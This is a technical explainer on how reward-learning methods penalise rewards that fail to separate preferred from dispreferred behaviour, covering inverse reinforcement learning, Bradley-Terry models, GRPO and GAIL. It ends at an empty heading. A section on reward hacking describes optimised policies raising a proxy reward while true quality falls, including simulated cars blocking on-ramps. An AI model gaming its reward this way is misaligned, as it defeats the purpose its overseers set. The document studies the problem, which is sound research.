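# Penalising reward functions that fail to separate preferred from dispreferred behaviour

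## What does it mean for a learned reward to separate good behaviour from bad?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. For many tasks nobody can write that score down as a formula, so engineers train a model to produce it, using examples of what people do or prefer. Many scoring rules fit any given set of examples, and some fit only because they don't distinguish between behaviours. For example, a rule that gives everything zero contradicts no demonstration. A separation penalty is a term in the training of a reward that rules out such scoring rules. The penalty is larger when preferred and dispreferred behaviour score alike, so training pushes their scores apart.

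These penalties have no single name. Different research traditions use different terms, such as margins, discriminators, contrastive losses or reward variance, and their papers often do not cite each other. Names vary even within one tradition. For example, Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has one section on a "preference margin loss" and another on "margin-based regularization".

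### Policies, rewards and the two kinds of data

A *policy* is the system in training, described as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, one complete piece of behaviour, such as the positions and steering commands of a whole drive or the full text of a chatbot's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats a language model's prompt as the situation and its whole response as a single action. This makes language models a simple case, with one prompt, one response and one score. A drive is more complicated because rewards arrive at every step, so it is judged by its *return*, the sum of those rewards with later ones discounted.

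Writing a good reward by hand is hard. A self-driving car's reward, for example, would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more, and several of these are difficult to measure (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). A *reward model* is a learned function that replaces the handwritten reward and gives each trajectory a score. For language, engineers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

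The examples come in two kinds. *Demonstrations* are records of somebody doing the task well, and inferring a reward from them is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). A record of a good drive, for example, doesn't show which other drives would have been worse, or by how much.

*Preference pairs* do include an alternative. Each consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

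The usual way to turn such labels into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The *gap* is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the dispreferred one. The model gives the observed choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. Training minimises the *Bradley-Terry loss*, log(1 + exp(−gap)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and falls toward zero as the gap widens, so it already mildly penalises poor separation.

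Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces in three steps, as Lambert describes it: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

Suppose the data are demonstrations, and the task is to find a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because every policy earns the same return, but it also makes a policy that acts at random optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that first formalised the problem.

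More demonstrations do not rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this reward remains a candidate even for an observer who sees the expert's entire policy rather than samples from it. Calling the expert optimal means only that no other policy earns more reward, and under a zero reward all policies earn the same.

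Requiring a learned reward to separate good behaviour from bad rules out the zero reward, but does not by itself produce the right one. For example, a reward could give a fixed amount for the action the expert chose in each state and nothing for any other action, a simple version of an example in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. This reward separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives very sharply, but it contains only a list of the expert's choices, so it would be useless for predicting what the same expert would do on a different road.

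Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, find that the zero reward can arise from both demonstrations and comparisons. For demonstrations, their method computes the whole set of rewards under which the expert is close to optimal, and that set always includes zero, however tight the tolerance. For comparisons, the problem arises when people disagree. If one person prefers response A to response B and another prefers B to A, a reward that favours either response by some amount is wrong by that amount on one of the two labels. Scoring A and B the same therefore makes the worst error as small as possible.

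The Bradley-Terry loss behaves similarly when labels split evenly, since a reward gap of zero then minimises it. When labels are consistent, a zero gap gives a loss of 0.69 and any gap in the right direction gives a lower one, so the zero reward doesn't minimise the loss. The zero reward is therefore mainly a problem when learning from demonstrations, which include no alternative behaviour for comparison, so the method has to supply one. Early IRL did this by choosing, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one that most favours the expert's policy over others. This idea became maximum-margin IRL. Kim and colleagues use the same approach, comparing the expert's policy with one that acts uniformly at random.

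### Why a gap has no meaning until the scale is fixed

Even if a bigger gap is better, it is hard to say how big it should be, because some changes to a reward alter the scores without changing behaviour. For example, adding the same constant to every response's score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

Tasks with many steps allow one more such change, *potential shaping*. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the Φ terms for later states cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy that starts there.

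Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an Oxford thesis, proves exactly how far this freedom goes. Two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if three operations turn one into the other: potential shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward around among the possible next states without changing its expected value. (In the endless tasks that the thesis covers, adding a constant is a special case of shaping. Where episodes can end early, a constant paid at every step does change behaviour, because longer episodes collect more of it.)

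Raw differences between scores can therefore be misleading. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. Multiplying it by a tiny number and by minus that number gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. A gap of 2 might be enormous for one reward model and negligible for another. Comparing them requires fixing the scale first, for instance by keeping all rewards between −1 and 1, as Kim and colleagues do.

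The Bradley-Terry model gives the gap between two rewards a unit of sorts, because a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. This works as long as people sometimes disagree. But once a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss without improving the ranking.

### Accuracy, gap and reward variance

Accuracy, reward variance and the gap all measure how well a reward separates responses, but a reward can do well on one and badly on another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the first two. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the right order. *Reward variance* is the average squared distance between the score of a response drawn from a given policy and that policy's mean score. It measures separation because it equals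 half the expected squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy.

A small invented example shows how they differ. One prompt has four possible responses, A to D, ordered from best to worst by true quality. The policy produces only A, B and C, and D came from another model. The human data contain one labelled pair, in which a person preferred A to D, and demonstrations from an expert who always answers A.

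| | Policy's probability | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A (best) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Score of B | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score of C | 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score of D (worst) | 0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Accuracy over all six pairs** | | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Gap on the labelled pair, A over D** | | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| **Expert's score minus policy's average** | | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
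| **Reward variance for this policy** | | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Rewards 1 and 2 agree on every ranking, so their accuracy is identical. Reward 1 has the wider gap on the labelled pair because it scores D far below everything else, but its scores for A, B and C, the responses that the policy actually gives, are within 0.2 of one another. Reward 2 has 36 times the variance of Reward 1.

Reward 3 has exactly the same variance as Reward 2, but it gets every comparison among A, B and C backwards. Variance measures only how spread out a reward's scores are, regardless of which behaviours score higher. Reward 3 also ranks the labelled pair correctly, so all three rewards would pass a test on that pair alone.

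Doubling every score in Reward 1 would double its gaps and quadruple its variance but leave its accuracy unchanged. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise rewards before comparing their variances.

### Separating what from what?

The table mixes three easily confused comparisons, and most of the disagreement about whether separation helps depends on which one a method targets.

*Labelled pairs* are the comparisons that people have judged. Reward models for language models train on these pairs, which stay the same once collected, however much the policy changes.

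*Expert against policy* compares demonstrations with the policy's current behaviour. No person has judged the policy's trajectories. They serve as *negatives*, the examples that the reward should score lower, only because they are not the expert's. The comparison changes as the policy trains. If the policy in the table learned to answer A every time, the difference between expert and policy would be zero under all three rewards, and there would be no legitimate difference left for a penalty to enforce.

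Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among the policy's own outputs, with no expert or labels involved. Reinforcement learning depends on these differences, because the policy produces several responses and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Doing well on one comparison guarantees little about the others, as Reward 1 shows. Razin and colleagues raise this problem with reward model benchmarks. Standard benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of ranked responses, while RLHF applies the reward model only to *on-policy* responses, which are sampled from the current policy. If these differ a lot from the benchmark responses, benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to training.

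### How the scores reach the policy

The usual training method is *policy gradient*. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored well. In RLHF the quantity to maximise is normally the average score minus a penalty:

average score − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy is the language model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The standard reason for the penalty, given by Liu and colleagues, is that a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model instead of improving.

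Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged only when the reward is the whole objective. With a KL penalty weighted by λ, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ. A reward model with wider gaps between scores therefore weakens the penalty's effect unless the scores are normalised.

Many recent systems use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a separate network to predict how much reward to expect, as a baseline for judging each response. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of responses to the same question. Each response then receives an *advantage*:

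advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. If one answer in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so the advantages are zero. The KL penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out.

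GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes scale within the group. For a group of A, B and C, Rewards 1 and 2 in the table therefore yield the same advantages, 1.22, 0 and −1.22, although the scores lie six times further apart under Reward 2. If the small differences in Reward 1 were mostly noise, GRPO would amplify that noise into advantages as large as those from Reward 2. Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient on the raw scores instead learns slowly when reward variance is low.

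### When the score goes up and quality goes down

All of this assumes that raising the score is good. A learned reward is a *proxy* for the *true reward*, the quality it is meant to measure. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving that exists before optimisation. A function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as training a policy on the true reward with its sign flipped. This would lower the true reward, but nobody would call it hacking, because the flipped reward was never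 a plausible proxy.

In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is short commuting times and the proxy is average speed, and the two go together under normal driving. But optimising average speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. True reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400. In their RLHF experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Unrestrained optimisation of the proxy lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2. In both experiments, the proxy was correlated with the true reward until optimisation led the policy into situations where the correlation no longer held.

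The invented table shows how this can happen to a reward that looks excellent. If Reward 2 gave D, the worst response, a score of 1.0 instead of −0.6, it would still rank the responses that the policy produces in the right order, and its variance over them would still be 0.18. But D would now have the highest score, and if the policy started to produce it, training would push the policy strongly towards it. The labelled pair is the only item in the data that would expose the fault.

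Skalse considers a stricter standard, under which a proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The thesis proves that a proxy can meet this standard only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it treats every policy as equally good. The zero reward is unhackable because it gives the policy nothing to pursue, which also makes it useless. Any penalty that forces a reward away from zero removes this protection, unless the resulting reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

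## How did early inverse reinforcement learning rule out rewards that explain nothing?

Between 2000 and 2008, researchers developed two ways to stop a learned reward from collapsing to zero. Margin methods require the demonstrated behaviour to earn more reward than the alternatives by some amount. Maximum entropy methods instead change the assumption about how the expert behaves, so that a zero reward predicts random behaviour and fits the demonstrations badly.

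### The widest gap to the next best action

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the rules of the environment and the expert's whole policy. For each state, Ng and Russell compare following the expert's policy throughout with taking a different action once and then following the policy. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such change would earn more reward.

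These comparisons are linear in the rewards. Let R list the reward of every state, let P hold the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's actions, and let P′ hold the same probabilities under some other action. The long-run value of following the expert is then (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The expert is optimal if, for every alternative P′ and in every state,

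(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

A reward of zero satisfies this with equality, so Ng and Russell add something to maximise:

sum over states of (value of the expert's action − value of the next best action) − λ × sum over states of |R(s)|

They also cap the size of the reward in any state, because otherwise the gap could grow without limit. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, the λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that a simpler reward is a better explanation. Standard linear programming software can solve the whole problem efficiently.

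The size penalty, weighted by λ, can make the zero reward optimal again. Doubling R doubles both the gaps and the size penalty, so it doubles the objective. If some reward makes the objective positive, the best solution is as large as the cap allows. If λ is so large that no reward does, the best solution is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to choose λ to get the sparsest possible reward that is not zero.

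In practice, the learner usually has recorded trajectories, not the expert's full policy. For this case, Ng and Russell compare the expert with a growing list of policies, starting with a random one. At each step, they choose the reward that most favours the expert over the policies on the list, train a new policy on that reward, and add that policy to the list. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls this version impractical but an important first step.

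### A margin over the policies found so far

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that loop into an algorithm with guarantees. They describe each state by a few features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. A policy's return is then its weights multiplied by its *feature expectations*, the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. The algorithm repeats three steps:

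1. Find the weights, with a vector length of at most 1, that maximise the margin t, the smallest amount by which the expert outscores any policy found so far.
2. Stop if t is below a small tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 1.

For example, suppose an expert crosses a field over four squares of road and no mud, which gives the feature counts (4, 0). Another route cuts a corner, with counts (3, 1), and a third goes entirely through mud, with counts (0, 4). Weights of zero give all three routes a score of zero. If the algorithm begins with the mud route, the best weights of length 1 are about (0.71, −0.71), which score the expert's route 5.66 higher than the mud route. The best route under those weights is the expert's. Once the algorithm adds that route to the list, no weights can score the expert above it, so the largest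 possible margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

Once the learner matches the expert, the best achievable margin is zero, so zero weights do as well as any others. The algorithm uses separation only to find the next policy to try. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward. They prove that the learner performs close to the expert under that reward, provided that it is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If two policies have feature expectations within ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under any reward with weights of length 1 or less. The number of rounds needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states. An early application taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's preferences over 24 features, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018).

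Finding the weights in step 1 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert and the other contains the learner's policies so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore treats the reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, an idea that adversarial imitation later built on.

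### Larger margins for larger departures

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to plan routes over new terrain after seeing a few routes that a person had drawn. They made the required margin over each alternative route grow with its *loss*, a measure of how far it departs from the demonstration. In the simplest version, the loss is the number of squares that the alternative visits and the demonstration does not. They considered a uniform margin too crude because a path that strays from the demonstration by one square is nearly right, while one that shares no squares with it is probably bad.

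The method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy, for every alternative route,

score of the demonstration ≥ score of the alternative + loss of the alternative

In the field example, the corner-cutting route leaves the expert's path for one square and the mud route for four, so the required margins are 1 and 4. If r is the weight on road and m is the weight on mud, the expert's route outscores the corner-cutting route by r − m and the mud route by 4(r − m), so both margins require r − m to be at least 1. The smallest weights that meet both margins are r = 0.5 and m = −0.5, which give the expert's route a score of 2, the corner-cutting route 1 and the mud route −2.

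If the required margin is instead 4 for both alternatives, the corner-cutting route requires r − m to be at least 4, and the smallest weights are (2, −2). These score the routes at 8, 4 and −8, which are four times the earlier scores and give the same ranking. A margin therefore constrains nothing unless the size of the reward is bounded, because otherwise any reward that puts the expert even slightly ahead can be scaled up to meet any margin.

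The choice of margins matters once the weights are bounded. If the weight vector can be no longer than (0.5, −0.5), the expert's lead over the corner-cutting route cannot exceed 1. The scaled margins can still be met exactly, but a uniform margin of 4 cannot, and training would focus on separating two nearly identical routes. Ratliff and colleagues also prove a limit on the total loss over a series of planning problems, and note that uniform margins would give a much weaker limit, which worsens as the map grows.

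A real map has too many possible routes to list, so the algorithm looks only for the one that most violates its margin. It adds the loss to the current reward and uses an ordinary route planner to find the best path under the sum. This path scores well but differs greatly from the demonstration. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from that path's, while also shrinking them slightly. The weights can start at zero. In the field example, all three routes then tie on reward, so the planner returns the mud route, which has the largest loss. The demonstration's feature counts differ from the mud route's by (4, −4), and a step one-eighth of that size gives weights of (0.5, −0.5). With the loss added, the three routes now tie at 2, so the demonstration meets both margins exactly.

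Choosing the smallest weights is a convention, since weights of (0, −1) meet the same margins. It can cause trouble on another map. The smallest weights, (0.5, −0.5), reward the robot for every square of road, so a six-square detour by road would score 3 and beat the expert's four squares, which score 2. For this kind of planning, Ratliff and colleagues require every step to have a negative reward, which rules out paths that collect endless reward by wandering.

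In their experiments on satellite images, a single demonstration that kept to the road taught the planner to follow roads elsewhere on the map, and one that stayed among trees taught it to hide. A classifier that copied the teacher's next step did worse. It predicted 70% to 85% of individual steps correctly, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Real experts are not optimal, and the margin methods handle this in different ways. The basic linear programme requires a reward under which all the expert's actions are optimal. When the features cannot express such a reward, Ng and Russell replace the requirement with a soft penalty, and they name suboptimal experts as an important open problem. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding", but they guarantee performance only relative to the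 expert's, so the guarantee is weak when the expert is mediocre. Ratliff and colleagues penalise a demonstration that misses its margin rather than ruling it out, and do not claim that the teacher has an underlying reward.

These choices can lead to wrong predictions when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the expert makes ten trips, taking the road eight times and cutting the corner twice. No reward can make each route better than the other. Maximum margin planning incurs a penalty on the two trips that cut the corner and learns that the road is best, so it predicts that the expert will never cut the corner.

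Matching feature expectations leaves a different problem, because a learner can match them with routes the expert never took. The expert's average counts are (3.8, 0.2). A learner can match these by cutting the corner on 20% of trips, as the expert does, or by driving straight through the mud on 5% of trips and taking the road on the rest. Both mixtures earn the expert's average return under any weights, even though the expert never drove straight through the mud.

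In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wrote that margin methods have significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. They also wrote that feature matching offers no way to choose among the mixtures of policies that match the demonstrated features.

### Assuming noise instead of asking for a margin

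Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the expert's feature counts, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that is as spread out as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

probability of a route = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all routes

The model assigns equal probability to equally good routes and exponentially less to worse ones. Training finds the weights that make the observed trips most probable. Each step moves the weights by the difference between the expert's average feature counts and the model's predicted counts, and training stops when the two match.

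Under this assumption, the zero reward predicts that the expert picks routes at random. In the field, it gives each route a probability of one in three, which fits the ten trips badly. The best fit has r − m at about 1.45 and predicts the road on 81% of trips, the cut corner on 19% and the mud on about 0.2%.

The size of the reward now reflects how consistently the expert chooses, but this works only if the choices sometimes vary, as with the Bradley-Terry loss. If all ten trips had followed the road, weights of (0.5, −0.5) would give that route a probability of 72% and weights of (2, −2) would give it 98%, and the fit would keep improving as the weights grew. Maximum entropy IRL therefore needs a bound on reward size when the expert is perfectly consistent, just as the margin methods do. The training algorithm used by Ziebart and colleagues effectively provides one.

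The maximum entropy method was tested on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The task was to predict a driver's route from its start and destination, on 7,403 trips kept out of training. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, against 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the real route on 53.0% of trips, against 46.6% for maximum margin planning. The improvement is modest, and the test measured only how well each method predicted what imperfect drivers do, not whether either reward would produce better driving.

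Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later variant that handles random events more carefully, had become the most popular form of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

### Why regularisation excludes constant rewards

*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea. Under a constant reward, all policies are normally equally good. But suppose the expert maximises the return minus a *regulariser*, a strongly convex function of the policy's action probabilities. Because this function curves upwards in every direction, exactly one policy is best for any given reward, as Geist and colleagues showed in 2019. Maximum entropy IRL is the case in which the regulariser is negative entropy.

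IRL then looks for the reward that maximises

expert's regularised return − highest regularised return of any policy

This can never exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the expert's policy is the best one. Without the regulariser, a constant reward would reach zero for every expert. The objective contains no margin, but with negative entropy as the regulariser, a constant reward makes choosing at random the only best policy, so it can explain only an expert who chooses at random.

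Jeon and colleagues show that, in the entropy case, one solution for the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. If an expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, the two rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, a gap of 1.39. If the expert turns left 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9. The gap therefore depends on how consistent the expert is, and it scales with the strength of the regulariser.

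Like any reward that only lists the expert's choices, this solution would transfer badly to a new road. Excluding constant rewards still leaves all the rewards that potential shaping can produce from this one. Cao and colleagues show that narrowing them down takes further evidence, such as the same expert's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The approach also works only if the expert's mistakes have the form it assumes. Skalse points out that any IRL method needs some model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the true relationship is very complex. If a driver always misses the same turning out of habit, a maximum entropy model would infer that the driver dislikes that turning.

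### The same penalty in automated planning, 2026

Margin methods remain in use. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) cites none of the IRL papers above but uses a very similar penalty in automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It trains neural networks on small problems that a conventional planner has solved optimally, then tests them on much larger ones. For each available action, the network predicts a Q-value, the total cost of reaching the goal through that action. The policy takes the action with the lowest predicted Q-value.

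The training data contain the correct cost only for the action the teacher took. With ordinary training, the networks learned those costs well but gave nearly the same cost to every other action. This was equivalent to a constant reward, and the resulting policies chose actions almost at random.

The remedy is a penalty on every action that the teacher did not take:

penalty = sum over non-teacher actions of max(0, B − predicted cost of the action)

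B is the least that a non-teacher action should cost. The penalty is zero when the predicted cost is at or above B and rises steadily as the prediction falls below it. Müller and colleagues add this penalty, with equal weight, to the error on the teacher's action, and test two choices of B. The *explicit* version sets B to the true cost of the teacher's action plus 1. The *heuristic* version also computes a fast estimate of the non-teacher action's cost that never exceeds the true cost, and uses it as B whenever it is higher than the explicit value, which happens for 17% of non-teacher actions.

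A margin of 1 has a definite meaning here because the network has to reproduce the known costs of the teacher's actions, so it cannot meet the margin by inflating all its predictions. The table gives averages over ten types of planning problem for three network designs.

| | No penalty | Explicit | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference between teacher and other actions** | | | |
| R-GNN | 0.71 | 4.69 | 97.55 |
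| OE | 0.96 | 7.66 | 46.25 |
| OAE | 0.84 | 6.66 | 152.52 |
| **Error on the teacher's action** | | | |
| R-GNN | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| OE | 1.37 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| OAE | 2.15 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The penalties greatly improved performance in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The R-GNN network handled problems of up to 5 objects without a penalty, 54 with the explicit penalty and 55 with the heuristic one. On a set of harder competition problems, the two penalised versions solved 57.9% and 59.7%, compared with 27.0% for the previous standard approach, which predicts a cost for each state instead of each action, and 54.9% for LAMA-first, a strong conventional planner.

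When several actions are equally good, the penalty wrongly teaches the network that the teacher's action is better than the others. Müller and colleagues accept this because the teacher's action is still optimal. In the R-GNN network, the heuristic version separated actions about 20 times as widely as the explicit version, but solved only 1.8 percentage points more of the competition problems. The extra width comes mainly from dead ends, actions that put the goal out of reach, to which the heuristic version assigns a cost of 1,120.

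## How does adversarial imitation turn separation into a penalty on the reward?

Early IRL methods could separate the expert from other policies only by features that an engineer had chosen, such as squares of road and mud. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) removed that restriction by training a neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and using its output as the reward. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derived this method from maximum entropy IRL by adding a penalty on the reward function. The form of that penalty determines how far the reward can separate the expert from the policy.

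### From a penalty to a distance

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so a cost of −5 is a reward of 5. Their version of IRL looks for the cost function c that maximises

policy's expected cost − policy's entropy − expert's expected cost − ψ(c)

Here ψ is any convex penalty on the cost function c, and the policy is always the best response to c, meaning the policy with the lowest cost minus entropy. A good cost function therefore assigns the expert a low cost compared with even that policy.

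The first step in the derivation is to write each expected cost as a sum. A policy's *occupancy measure*, ρ(s, a), is how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) × c(s, a) over all states and actions, so the difference between its cost and the expert's is the sum of (ρ_policy − ρ_expert) × c.

Next comes a change of order. IRL finds the best policy for each cost function and then picks the cost function. The objective is concave in the costs and convex in the occupancy measure, so picking the policy first, against the cost function that is worst for it, leads to the same solution. For a fixed policy, the part that depends on c is

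the largest value, over all c, of: sum of (ρ_policy − ρ_expert) × c − ψ(c)

Mathematicians call this the *convex conjugate* of ψ and write it ψ*(ρ_policy − ρ_expert). The cost function has now dropped out of the problem. Running IRL and then training a policy on the result gives the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_policy − ρ_expert) − policy's entropy

The conjugate acts as a distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and each penalty gives a different distance. With no penalty, even the smallest mismatch can make this distance infinite, so the policy has to match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon consider exact matching useless in practice because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions, and the policy could never visit them.

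Abbeel and Ng's method is a special case at the other extreme. Its penalty is zero for any weighted sum of the chosen features whose weight vector has length at most 1, and infinite for every other cost function. The distance between the two policies is then the length of the difference between their feature expectations. This distance is easy to compute, but it leaves out any difference the features don't describe.

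### GAIL's own penalty

GAIL allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the average, over the expert's behaviour, of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − exp(c))

| Cost of the expert's action | −0.1 | −0.69 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the expert's action | 0.1 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Penalty g | 2.45 | 1.39 | 5.01 |
| Reward minus penalty | −2.35 | −0.69 | −0.01 |

The penalty is lowest when the expert's reward is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. It rises steeply as that reward falls towards zero, the minimum in GAIL, so GAIL heavily penalises a reward function that fails to favour the expert. The penalty also rises as the expert's reward grows above 0.69, and at high rewards any further increase in reward raises the penalty by almost the same amount.

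The last row of the table shows that raising the expert's reward from 0.1 to 0.69 improves the objective by 1.66. Raising it from 0.69 to 5 adds another 0.69, and going beyond 5 adds less than 0.01. But any reward for things that the policy also does lowers the objective by its full amount. Where the expert and the policy behave alike, a very large reward therefore lowers the objective more than it raises it.

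### Why the discriminator measures a density ratio

Putting g into the objective cancels the expert's linear terms, because −c appears once as a gain and once as a penalty. For each state and action, this leaves

ρ_expert × log(1 − exp(c)) + ρ_policy × c

Since c is negative, D = 1 − exp(c) lies between 0 and 1, and the expression becomes

ρ_expert × log D + ρ_policy × log(1 − D)

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where D is the probability that an action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability.) Finding the best penalised reward is therefore the same problem as training the discriminator. The reward is −log(1 − D).

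Setting the derivative to zero gives the best discriminator:

D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_policy)

Its log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), equal the log *density ratio* log(ρ_expert / ρ_policy), which measures how much more often the expert does something than the policy does.

Suppose the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the policy does the reverse. The best discriminator outputs 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, with log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39. GAIL's rewards are 1.61 for left and 0.22 for right, so the policy starts to turn left more often. Once it turns left 80% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, and both earn 0.69.

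A successful run thus ends with a constant reward, which separation penalties are supposed to exclude. This does no harm if the aim is only to copy the expert, because the policy has already learned to do so. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant. On Ho and Ermon's scale, the divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, 0.39 at the start of this example and 1.39 when they do not overlap.

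GAIL's penalty limits separation only where the policy's behaviour overlaps with the expert's. If the expert does something that the policy never does, the density ratio there is infinite, and so is the optimal reward.

GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy, one step at a time, and limits how far each step can move the policy. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On Humanoid, a 3D walking figure, with 80 demonstrations of about 50 steps each, GAIL scored 10,201 and the expert 9,575. Matching feature expectations scored 5,093, and *behavioural cloning*, which predicts the expert's next action, scored 1,397. On Ant, a four-legged robot, feature matching did worse than acting at random. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needs a lot of practice, about as much as training on the true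 reward would take.

### Keeping a reward that can be reused

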